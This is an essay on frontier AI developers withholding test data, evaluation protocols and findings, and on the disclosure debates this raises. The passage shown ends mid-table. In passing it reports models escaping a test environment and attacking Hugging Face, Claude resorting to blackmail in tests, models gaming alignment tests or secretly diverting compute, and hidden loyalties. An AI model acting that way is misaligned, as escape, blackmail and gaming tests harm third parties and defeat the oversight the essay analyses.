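# Concentration of power when AI developers keep verification data, test protocols and findings private

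## What AI developers keep private, and how it could become power

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models. Each of these frontier developers knows things about its own systems that outsiders can't look up, such as how a model scored on unpublished tests, how much of the company's research the model now does, and what it has discovered. Much of this is ordinary business secrecy, but it raises more concern than most because decisions far outside the companies depend on the hidden information, and because whoever holds it might turn it into lasting wealth or political influence.

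A party has a knowledge advantage when it has information it can act on but others cannot learn or check. People disagree about whether a frontier AI developer's knowledge advantage could become lasting power and, if so, what the developer should have to disclose, to whom and when.

### The private material

Verification data are the records needed to check a developer's claim, such as raw test results, training records and figures on how staff use the models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model was a sharp jump over earlier models, which raised the question of whether AI had begun to speed up AI development. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic as saying that these interviews were its most direct evidence but also "the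 piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal research.

An evaluation protocol sets a test's tasks, prompts, number of attempts and scoring, and which results the tester reports. Small choices in the protocol can tilt a conclusion. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited an internal survey on use of the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument using non-public material. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. A reader who has only the headline result cannot catch a mistake like that. Anthropic accepts the general point, writing in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that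 "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it".

An AI-generated finding is a result, such as a proof, a drug candidate or a security flaw, that comes mainly from an AI system. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Their statement does not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

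Outsiders want verification data and test protocols so they can judge the developer, but they want findings for their own use, such as to repair a system or make a medicine. A finding can be valuable even to people who have no interest in the company.

### Who can see what

A developer's staff see the most, though not all of them see everything. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, restricted access to the cryptographic findings. Developers also control what others see. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what is disclosed and how to interpret it. But developers lack some information themselves. Information about how a model behaves in a hospital or a benefits office is available to the organisation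 that uses it, and often nobody collects it.

Rivals can buy or download a released model and read whatever its maker publishes, but developers work to keep other information from them. For example, when METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

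Business customers need to know how a model will perform in their own setting, but Kalkar and colleagues find that they rarely have the information from the developer that they need to test this. Relying on a vendor for information can also hinder oversight, as a case involving an older kind of software shows. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside firm, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to supply credible and complete records in time, which hampered later audits.

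Outside evaluators generally have more access than customers and less than employees, but how much they get varies from one engagement to the next. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models), answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one member of staff and ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. The terms let Anthropic veto publication, but it did not use the veto and cut nothing.

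In a newer arrangement, an outside assessor called an embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the engineers. It also states that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Information also doesn't spread freely within an evaluating organisation. According to METR (2026), only the METR researchers directly involved know about the most sensitive unreleased models, and they refer to them by codename.

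The US government sees a good deal of what AI developers keep from the public, through private channels. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three frontier developers told the National Security Agency, the country's code-breaking service, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. VandeHei also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names no sources for this. If the account is right, the government shares part of the developers' knowledge advantage, but everyone else remains at the same disadvantage.

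The public gets released models, company announcements and redacted reports. For one earlier Anthropic report, METR had a version with five passages missing from the public copy, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. So far, the law adds little to what the public gets. Illinois has passed a disclosure requirement that takes effect in January 2028. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them.

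### Private facts, asymmetries and monopolies

Arguments about AI secrecy often slide between three conditions that differ a great deal in how much power they can confer.

A private fact is one that its holder has not published. Many private facts, such as the rent on a developer's offices, give nobody power over anyone else.

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a deal knows more than the other about something relevant to the deal. For example, an employer might buy a model to screen job applicants but have no way to learn how often it misjudged people in the developer's own tests. Competition alone does not remove the asymmetry, because the employer would be no better off choosing among ten developers if they all kept such records private.

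A monopoly of knowledge is rarer. It exists when one party, or a group that acts as one, holds knowledge that nobody else has another way to get. The phrase goes back to the Canadian economic historian Harold Innis.

The cryptographic weaknesses meet the first two descriptions. They are private, and every bank that relies on the affected mathematics knows less about its own exposure than two AI companies do. They do not clearly meet the third, because Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately. Independent rediscovery, in which a second party finds by its own work what the first has kept secret, is the most common reason to doubt that a private fact will stay a monopoly. But separate holders weaken a monopoly only if at least one of them is willing to talk, sell or compete. In this case, the two companies and the government coordinated what to say and when, so a bank waiting for details gained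 little from there being two discoverers.

### Why knowledge can be fenced off

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, as with a mathematical proof. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes this point about public benchmarks, which one research group can use without stopping another from using them. If non-rivalry were the only consideration, secrecy would be wasteful, since the holder would lose nothing by sharing.

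But a holder can still keep others out. The simplest way is to stay silent and maintain good computer security. Trade secret law also helps, and because it protects commercially valuable information only while the owner keeps it secret, it gives the owner a continuing reason not to publish. A lack of resources can exclude others even after publication, since a training recipe is of limited use to a university department that cannot afford to run it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how data, computing power and engineering talent have moved from universities to private laboratories, so that academics struggle to reproduce or contest the systems they increasingly depend on.

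Sharing does use up two things. One is the lead: a method that every rival knows still works, but it no longer puts anyone ahead. The other is a test question. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the power of a question to tell good models from better ones is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current models, and φ is a function that peaks when the two are equal. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models have already got wind of the question. At z = 1 the question measures nothing. Publishing live test questions therefore destroys part of their value, whereas publishing the procedure (who wrote the test, how they checked for leaks) does no such damage in the model. These are assumptions about how tests age and not measurements, though anyone who has set an exam will find them plausible.

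### Four links from secrecy to power

Secrecy could help an AI developer gain power in a self-reinforcing loop. If a developer withholds verification data, test protocols or findings, others can't check or use them. The developer could then make better decisions than others, or set the terms on which they act. It could use the resulting money or influence to protect its secrecy, and repeat the process from a stronger position. Each step depends on conditions that may not hold.

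Withholding information gives a developer power only if the information is valuable and stays secret. Secrets can get out when staff change jobs or spies steal them, and legislators can compel disclosure. The encryption work suggests that secrecy can last for months. By VandeHei's account, people had been discussing it privately since the summer. Although that is a long time in this industry, it leaves little time to build lasting power.

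Keeping information private excludes outsiders only if they also lack a substitute for it, and they often have one. METR judged that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not support the report's conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. Anyone with an account can test a released model. Substitutes are scarcest for unreleased models that a developer uses internally, and for facts about the company itself, such as how it divides its computing power.

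The third link, from exclusive knowledge to advantage, takes two forms. In the first, the developer makes better investment decisions because it knows which research direction failed or which product is about to become obsolete. This works only if the private evidence is informative, managers interpret it correctly, and they have the money and computers to act on it. In the second, the developer shapes other people's decisions. Whoever designs and maintains a benchmark chooses which abilities count, how much weight each one gets and when to retire the test. Esposito and Zhang call the resulting influence over what investors, regulators and the public believe to be true "epistemic power". It lasts only as long as those people rely on the test, so a regulator with its own tests, or a buyer who runs a trial first, avoids much of it.

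The loop closes if developers' gains help them protect their private information faster than rivals, leaks and legislators erode that protection. In an extension of their model, Esposito and Zhang show that the more a test score affects market access, regulation or reputation, the more a company stands to gain by influencing the test's design. Kalkar and colleagues note that independent evaluation today relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Evaluators who need to be invited back therefore also have a reason to be tactful. But prominence attracts scrutiny too. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 under mounting public and political pressure, which is the opposite of what the fourth link predicts.

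Up to this point the chain describes a familiar market problem, with high prices, misled buyers and excluded competitors. The usual remedies are new entrants, competition law and better rules. Writers on AI and the seizure of power are concerned with an outcome that those remedies could not fix. If AI systems do much of the research, whoever leads in knowledge could use that lead to gain the next one, and could do so in weapons, medicine, finance and persuasion at once. If the leader also gained influence over the regulators, courts and elections that would normally check it, nobody could undo the result. These writers consider that permanence catastrophic, whether the power is held by a company, a government or the two together. Their claim is much harder to establish than the claim that developers keep important secrets, because all four links would have to hold for years, across many fields,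 against states that have their own intelligence services.

People who take the problem seriously fall into three camps on what to do. The first wants developers to publish the evidence behind their claims, and also their findings unless publication would be dangerous. The second would keep the material private because they think disclosure helps attackers and rivals and weakens the incentive to do the work. The third favours confidential access, in which vetted outsiders see private material, agree to keep some of it unpublished, and report their conclusions publicly.

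## The case for making the evidence public

Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) is the fullest recent argument for publication. Cotra works at METR, whose staff often see private material in confidence, but writes in a personal capacity. The essay is about loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems act against their makers' wishes and people can no longer stop them. After a run of incidents in which models misbehaved, many people proposed that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims, which Cotra thinks is the wrong first step.

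An audit needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it, and Cotra finds that both are missing. Developers' statements about loss of control are too general for anyone to prove or disprove, and no developer makes public claims that cover all the important questions. Nor is there a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but a good score may only mean that the model learned to pass the test during training.

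Cotra therefore wants developers to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone worries about certifying claims. Outside investigators, in Cotra's view, should work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for ways to test them, and should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators had not lied about what they saw, but they could draw their own conclusions from the evidence. The long-term aim is international technical standards for the whole industry, and Cotra doubts that anyone can write those without knowing what developers do now and how well it works.

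Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that publishing only safety cases would damage public understanding. A safety case is a company's argument that its system is safe, while a risk report compiles the evidence about how dangerous the situation is, whether that evidence is reassuring or alarming.

It is still unclear how much the public needs to see. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates generating facts from analysing evidence, and suggests that they require different skills. Somebody with access has to generate the facts, but anyone can analyse them once they are published. An argument for openness may therefore require full publication, or only that one independent person be given access.

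### Rivals, scientists and evaluators

Cotra expects publication to help rival developers first. To agree on standards, companies have to understand each other's safety methods well enough to try them on their own models. Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share this detail in private, so they mostly learn from each other's public papers and risk reports. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read these documents closely, and says the documents rarely contain enough practical detail.

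For this purpose, the information has to reach rivals but not necessarily the public. Cotra grants that a private exchange between companies could work in theory, but says that people who have tried it found it very difficult. It may be getting easier. Nine days before Cotra's essay, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. A proposal in Congress would exempt some sharing from antitrust law, but it covers data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, not the training and monitoring methods Cotra has in mind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research as a way to stop competition from driving standards down. That may well be right about safety, but a private exchange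 has mixed effects on the concentration of power, because it turns several companies' separate knowledge advantages into one that they share over everyone else.

Publication would also help scientists outside AI companies contribute to debates about standards, which they currently know too little to do usefully. Cotra values their incentives as much as their fresh ideas, since a catastrophe would harm them like anyone else, but they gain much less than company staff from faster development. Cotra expects the industry to strike a different balance between safety and speed if they are involved.

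The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, considers having a panel of vetted scientists review the evidence in confidence instead of publishing it. The plan is part of a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. It would make nearly all AI research public, including code and experiments, but keep the trained models and some of the data secret. It accepts that showing the evidence to academics and rival companies in confidence would help, because rivals have a strong incentive to report each other's recklessness. But a government would have to pick the right experts, and rivals share an interest in resisting rules that bind them all. Publishing the evidence removes the need to choose who may see it.

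Confidentiality also hinders the people bound by it. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Cotra describes how METR prepared a report on risk at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every question had to be clearly related to the risk of models misbehaving. METR could ask whether any model reasoned in a form people cannot read, and all four companies answered that none did. It could not ask them to describe their training in detail, so it had little chance of finding a problem it had not already thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. Then, for months, while the companies decided what to redact, only a small group within METR could discuss the material. When the group could finally talk to other researchers, new considerations and ways to frame the problem came up at once.

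This is one insider's account, but it is specific. Some of the problems it describes could be fixed without publication, since an embedded evaluator with more freedom could ask open-ended questions. The isolation is harder to fix, because people bound to secrecy cannot discuss their work with outsiders who might have the idea they are missing.

The remaining benefit Cotra lists is that outsiders can check the evaluators. When evaluators report only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they did the work well. Requiring them to publish their evidence and methods lets other scientists spot careless evaluators and reduces what a company gains by hiring a friendly one. METR itself has been suspected of being too friendly. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees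 of AI companies. A reader who agrees with Gyges can discount METR's opinions and still use the evidence it publishes.

A second confidential evaluator could review the first one's work, but that would not help anyone who doubted both. This is a strong reason to publish the evidence. But a published report still cannot show what the evaluator never asked about or what the company withheld.

### Withheld safety research

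Developers may be withholding ways to reduce danger as well as evidence of it. *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research private for commercial reasons. If one developer finds a training method that stops its models from cheating on tasks and keeps it private, a rival might release a model that cheats and spend months looking for a method that already exists. Academics are in a worse position because they have to guess what the companies are working on. They repeat some of that work and neglect other problems that they wrongly assume the companies have covered. If one company ends up far ahead of the rest, it may be one that never had the best safety methods.

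The essay suggests several motives for keeping safety evidence private. Customers pay for reliability, so a company may want to be the only safe supplier. If the law tightens, companies that can already comply will win business. And a company that has found a safety method too expensive to use may want to avoid questions about why it isn't using it.

There is little evidence that companies act on these motives. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that the company published most of its research relevant to extinction risk, though he acknowledged that colleagues might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, reported pushback on several projects. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic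 researchers said they were fairly free to publish, limited mainly by the effort of writing things up. The essay presents it as clear that companies keep some safety research internal, but treats the reasons as much less certain. It suggests that lack of time and the small size of many improvements probably explain most of it. Some safety research would also help people build more capable or more dangerous systems, which is a legitimate reason to withhold it.

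The better evidence for making safety data public comes from self-driving cars. In a 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry and found that companies treated safety knowledge from crash data as a competitive edge. One interviewee complained that cars around San Francisco "just collect the same data over and over". This is a firsthand account of wasteful duplication, though from another industry.

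If the only aim is to make rivals' models safer, a trusted go-between would be enough. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. According to the essay, the agreement does not appear to cover remedies. Academics would gain nothing from such an exchange, so publication matters more to them. Even a list of what each company had tried and abandoned would save them a good deal of work. A law requiring publication could backfire, however, because companies might relabel safety research as something else or do less of it, according to the essay. Secrecy may even have a small benefit, since a company that cannot borrow a rival's methods has to build a safety team that understands its own.

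### Power and the grounds of decisions

The argument from power would hold even if publication did nothing for research. Cotra writes in the July essay that AI systems will soon make millions of consequential decisions a day, and that the public has an interest in knowing how developers trained them. This reflects the old democratic idea that people subject to a decision should be able to examine the grounds for it rather than having to take the decision-maker's word.

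A party that alone holds the evidence can settle disputes in its own favour by publishing only the records that help its case. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) observes that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress test results that point to weak safeguards. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes a researcher named Wildeford as saying that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* adds that the usual arrangement lets companies carry on until someone else shows that a system is dangerous. If critics must prove the danger while the company holds the evidence, gaps in the public record help the company.

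These complaints do not all require full publication. Wildeford's remark comes in a passage that recommends outside audits. Brundage (2026) finds that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and the public doesn't see everything in those fields either. Shoppers, for example, rely on food inspectors without reading the factory's records. They need inspectors who are independent of the factory, and a way to complain if an inspector does a poor job. Some demands for openness are also narrower than full publication. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports on an open letter that asks for AI breaches to be made public, which a company could do without revealing how it trains its models.

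Inspection is a weaker safeguard when the inspector may not be trustworthy. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that whoever trains a model could give it secret loyalties, making it serve their interests without telling its users. An overworked government auditor might miss this, or an auditor might notice and not mind because the government shares the company's politics. The plan also imagines a regulator punishing a company that then claims the regulator is corrupt. Without the evidence, neither the courts nor the public can tell who is right. Similarly, VandeHei describes the US administration privately turning back unreleased models, and nobody outside can judge whether it had good reason.

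The plan's more ambitious reason for openness is that if every developer can read the leader's algorithms, the others can catch up, and nobody has much to gain by racing for a secret improvement. Only full or nearly full publication would achieve this, because an audit doesn't give rivals the algorithms. Rivals would still need the computing power to use them, so publication would narrow the leader's advantage without removing it.

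### Reproducibility

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court system because both assume that the people involved have biases and conflicts of interest. Norms such as reproducibility and peer review let anyone with the method and data try to repeat an experiment, so they don't have to rely on a stranger's integrity. Chesterman and Loy make a related point about universities, whose authority depends on making knowledge credible, open to challenge and independent of concentrated power. Academics who rely on a proprietary model remain responsible for results that they may be unable to audit.

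Test scores, for example, mean little when a model's training data included the questions, a problem researchers call train-test overlap. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* examined 30 models and found that developers gave the public usable information about overlap for only nine. They had released the training data for four of these, and had published their overlap figures and how they measured them for the other five. Outsiders could not measure overlap in the rest because they had no access to the training data.

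The paper would accept either the data or the figures, so it does not require full publication. An independent evaluator who saw the data in confidence could also produce the figures, and they would be more credible than the developer's own. One honest outsider is enough to check a single number, but scientific practice usually requires more, because others need the method to build on a result and a sceptic may catch an error that a chosen reviewer missed.

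Science is also slow. Cotra points out that in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, probably some eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. Publishing the evidence on AI would let scientists start working toward a consensus, but the decisions that evidence is meant to inform may have to be made before they reach one.

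### How far publication could go

Cotra does not expect perfect openness from outside investigations, because evaluators have limited time and companies will insist on redactions to protect intellectual property. Cotra's example is a report on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI published 37 pages on the incident and that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. Cotra believes a careful reader of the analysis can interpret the incident about as well as the people who wrote it. The analysis has an appendix on methods, but METR did not release its prompts or code, so an outsider could check the reasoning more easily than repeat the work.

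Publishing everything would also give away the algorithms. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its proposal. It estimates 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site and auditors issued redacted reports, and 14% if researchers could not leave the site or send information out. The group says that these are very rough estimates and that it has no security expertise. If they are roughly right, ordinary confidentiality already fails to protect almost half of algorithmic progress, so publication would add less leakage than it first appears.

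The group also admits that developers might run fewer tests of their models' misbehaviour if they had to publish every one. One reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* thought that the press had punished Anthropic for such openness when it reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail. For research inside companies, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes a milder duty to publish only high-level summaries of how developers use their own models. This would protect their working methods but give outside scientists little to analyse.

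Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system built on outside audits and thinks it could achieve a lot, especially with embedded evaluators. But Cotra also says that anything less than total transparency makes it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust. The September proposal could operate within such a system. Evaluators would see the material in confidence and then publish whatever evidence the company had not redacted.

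## The case for keeping it private

Companies defend redactions, and some of the people most worried about AI accept them. Examiners also kept their questions secret long before anyone tested a language model. Defenders of secrecy give four main reasons: publication can speed up rivals, some findings help attackers, developers need a period of exclusive use to justify their investment, and tests lose their value once models have trained on them. Each reason applies to different material, so a good reason to hide a training method may not justify hiding a test result.

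### Speeding up rivals

A frontier developer learns from its experiments which methods work, which fail and how much computing power each needs. A rival that reads the results can skip the failures. Even an announcement without details helps rivals, because it shows that something is possible and worth paying for. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020, for example, probably helped other groups build similar models sooner.

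If AI is already advancing faster than people can make it safe, the prospect of strengthening competitors is a reason for secrecy. In most industries it would be a reason to publish, since stronger competitors mean better and cheaper products. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the change. Anyone alarmed by that estimate has a reason not to give every other company the methods behind the speedup.

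Anthropic redacted the assessment on these grounds and later gave a British parliamentary committee the same reason. However, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI taking over its own development this quickly would probably kill everyone. He wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and urged Congress to demand the full version.

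Safety research can speed up rivals too. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers intended it to make models behave as people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, and the profits paid for research into more capable models. People still argue about whether the technique did more good than harm, which suggests that a company would struggle to judge which of its safety work is safe to publish.

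Knowing how capable a rival's AI systems are has a different effect from knowing how to build them. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* analyzes a race in which developers can cut corners on safety to get ahead. They may take more risks if they learn that they are close, and have less reason to take risks if they learn that they are far apart. Earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues had concluded that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information. In the newer model, this holds only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in capability makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, public knowledge does more good than harm. These results are theoretical, and nobody knows how decisive the AI race is.

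Secrecy also protects the leader. Cotra notes that if progress becomes steep enough, a small lead can quickly become overwhelming. Somebody who fears both a faster race and a single winner therefore has to decide which is worse. Secrecy may not slow progress permanently, either. *A small observation about the AI arms race* describes a scenario in which several companies closely guard different insights. If they cooperated late in the race, their combined insights could produce a much more sudden jump than steady publication would have.

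Protecting information from rivals can justify keeping training methods, the results of research experiments and details of how a company uses its computing power private. It does not justify withholding conclusions about risk, and Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely. It is also a poor reason to hide how often a model misbehaves or how a company worded a staff survey, since neither reveals how to train a model. Scores for unreleased models are a harder case because they show rivals how far ahead the leader is, even though they do not reveal training methods. The argument concerns publication, so it has little force against showing the material to someone who can be trusted not to pass it on.

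### Findings that help attackers

When an AI system finds a flaw in widely used software, publishing the details helps defenders repair it but also helps attackers exploit it. Attackers have the easier job because they need only one unrepaired system, while defenders have to repair them all. Security researchers therefore usually warn the software's maintainers, allow time for a repair, and then publish. Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to withhold their methods for attacking cryptography fits the early part of this practice.

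There is also a case for keeping flaws in AI models private. *On closed-door AI safety research* mostly criticizes the withholding of safety work, but it makes an exception for successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other weaknesses in those safeguards. For research that is both useful and dangerous, it suggests that a trusted intermediary could judge which details are safe to share.

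This reason is strong, but it applies to little of what companies keep private. It justifies withholding the working details of an attack, usually only until someone repairs the flaw. Some dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen, has no repair and never becomes safe to publish. The reason does not justify hiding that a flaw exists, how long the company has known about it or whom it has told. It also does not apply to most drug candidates or to proofs in pure mathematics. Even an account of a real attack can be fairly full, as the reports on the July attack on Hugging Face were.

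A company with weak safeguards can truthfully say that publishing the details of its tests would help attackers, but keeping them private also spares the company embarrassment. It could address both problems by publishing how many attacks succeeded, and against which safeguards, while withholding the prompts.

### A period of exclusive use

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on experiments and finds a method that halves the cost of training a model. If it has to publish the method immediately, its rivals get the same saving for free and can charge less because they don't have $1 billion to recover. A company that expects this may never run the experiments.

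Patent law gives an inventor exclusive use of an invention for a fixed period in exchange for publishing it. Trade secret law requires no publication and sets no time limit. It protects the owner against theft and breaches of confidentiality, but not against independent discovery, so the advantage lasts until someone else works out the method or the secret leaks.

According to two people familiar with the discussions, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Both companies hope to sell shares to the public at very high valuations, and investors will pay less for a company whose methods everyone can copy.

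The claim that publication would reduce investment is harder to show. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and Google went on spending heavily on AI. But OpenAI then used the design to build ChatGPT and overtook Google for a time, which is the outcome defenders of secrecy warn about. One case isn't enough to establish how much exclusivity the industry needs, or for how long. Google DeepMind reportedly embargoes strategic papers for six months, which suggests that a delay may sometimes be enough.

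Exclusive use of findings might also pay for safety research, since customers value a reliable model. A reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* doubted that this works for catastrophic risks. A customer bears only a tiny share of the harm from a global disaster, so it has little reason to pay extra for a supplier that makes one less likely. Companies care too little about their own greenhouse gas emissions for the same reason. The essay's author replied that reliability and preventing catastrophe overlap, since a model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks costs the customer money and is also a warning sign of something worse. Both points seem right. The commercial incentive supports research on failures that cost customers money, but it is weakest for catastrophic risks, where the public has the most at stake.

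Protecting trade secrets is a reason to keep methods, training data and records of failed experiments private, but it is not a reason to withhold bad news. According to the Financial Times, former Google DeepMind researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors, and of papers that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals' models. The first concern is about trade secrets and the second is about reputation. A former OpenAI policy researcher described a similar shift, saying it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

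Citing a person with knowledge of past dealings but no documents, Reuters reported that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a description of how a company trained a model to behave may be valuable to a rival and also be the only way for an outsider to tell whether the training worked.

### How a published test loses its value

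Contamination happens when a model gets information about a test's answers other than by using the ability the test is supposed to measure. In the simplest case, a researcher puts a benchmark's questions and answers online, and a developer then collects huge numbers of web pages as training text, including the benchmark, perhaps copied into a discussion forum or translated. Training makes the model better at predicting that text. When the model later takes the test, it can produce answers it has already seen, and its score rises even if its ability has not.

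*Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. It also describes a slower version of the problem, in which researchers keep whichever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark until the field has methods that suit that benchmark and little else. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an example that shows how large the effect can be. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but none of ten recent ones.

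Rewording benchmark questions doesn't reliably protect them from contamination. *CleanScore* (2026) recounts a study that tested twenty ways to update a benchmark, using five benchmarks and ten models. No method that preserved the questions' meaning significantly improved resistance to contamination across all five. Writing new questions works for a while, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that those soon end up in developers' training data too. Test-makers therefore commonly publish some questions for practice and keep the rest private, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

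Holding questions back solves less than it seems to. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify five routes by which a score can become inflated:

- **Direct:** the question itself is in the training data, word for word or paraphrased.
- **Derivative:** the question is secret, but the model trained on the published source behind it, such as a medical case report.
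- **Temporal:** the test asks for a prediction, but the model trained on text written after the outcome was known.
- **Distributional:** the question is new but follows such a familiar pattern that the model can answer without the intended reasoning, and often fails if someone changes the names or numbers.
- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test, in leftover files, on the web or by breaking out of the test environment.

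Keeping a test private closes only the direct route. The acquired route depends on what a particular model did in a particular run, so a benchmark's author cannot rule it out in advance. Whoever ran the test has to check the record and report what happened.

Angulo and colleagues also had two outside coders examine 41 documents, including developers' releases and evaluation papers. Only 13% reported how hard the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, and none addressed all five routes. These figures are rough because the coders often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, much of the missing information is about how the tests were run, and testers could publish that without revealing any test questions.

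Developers' secrecy about training data makes private tests more necessary. Outsiders usually can't check whether that data contains a benchmark's questions and discount the score if it does, so the test-maker has to keep the questions secret.

### Private questions, public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and replacing it regularly, but publishing its design. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

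They compare five tests. The SAT is an American college entrance exam. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the Face Recognition Vendor Test. The other three rank language models: SEAL, from the data company Scale AI; Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models; and HELM, from Stanford University.

| Test | Content | Design | Main difficulty |
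|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Private | Public, with studies of how well scores predict college grades | AI models pose a greater risk of leaks than human candidates |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test | Private, often even after testing | Published protocols and detailed results | Outsiders see little of the exact tasks |
| SEAL | Private | Methods and broad categories public, specifics hidden | Outsiders cannot repeat the results |
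| Chatbot Arena | Users supply new questions; the scoring rule is public | Largely open | Developers can tune models to the scoring and choose which versions to show |
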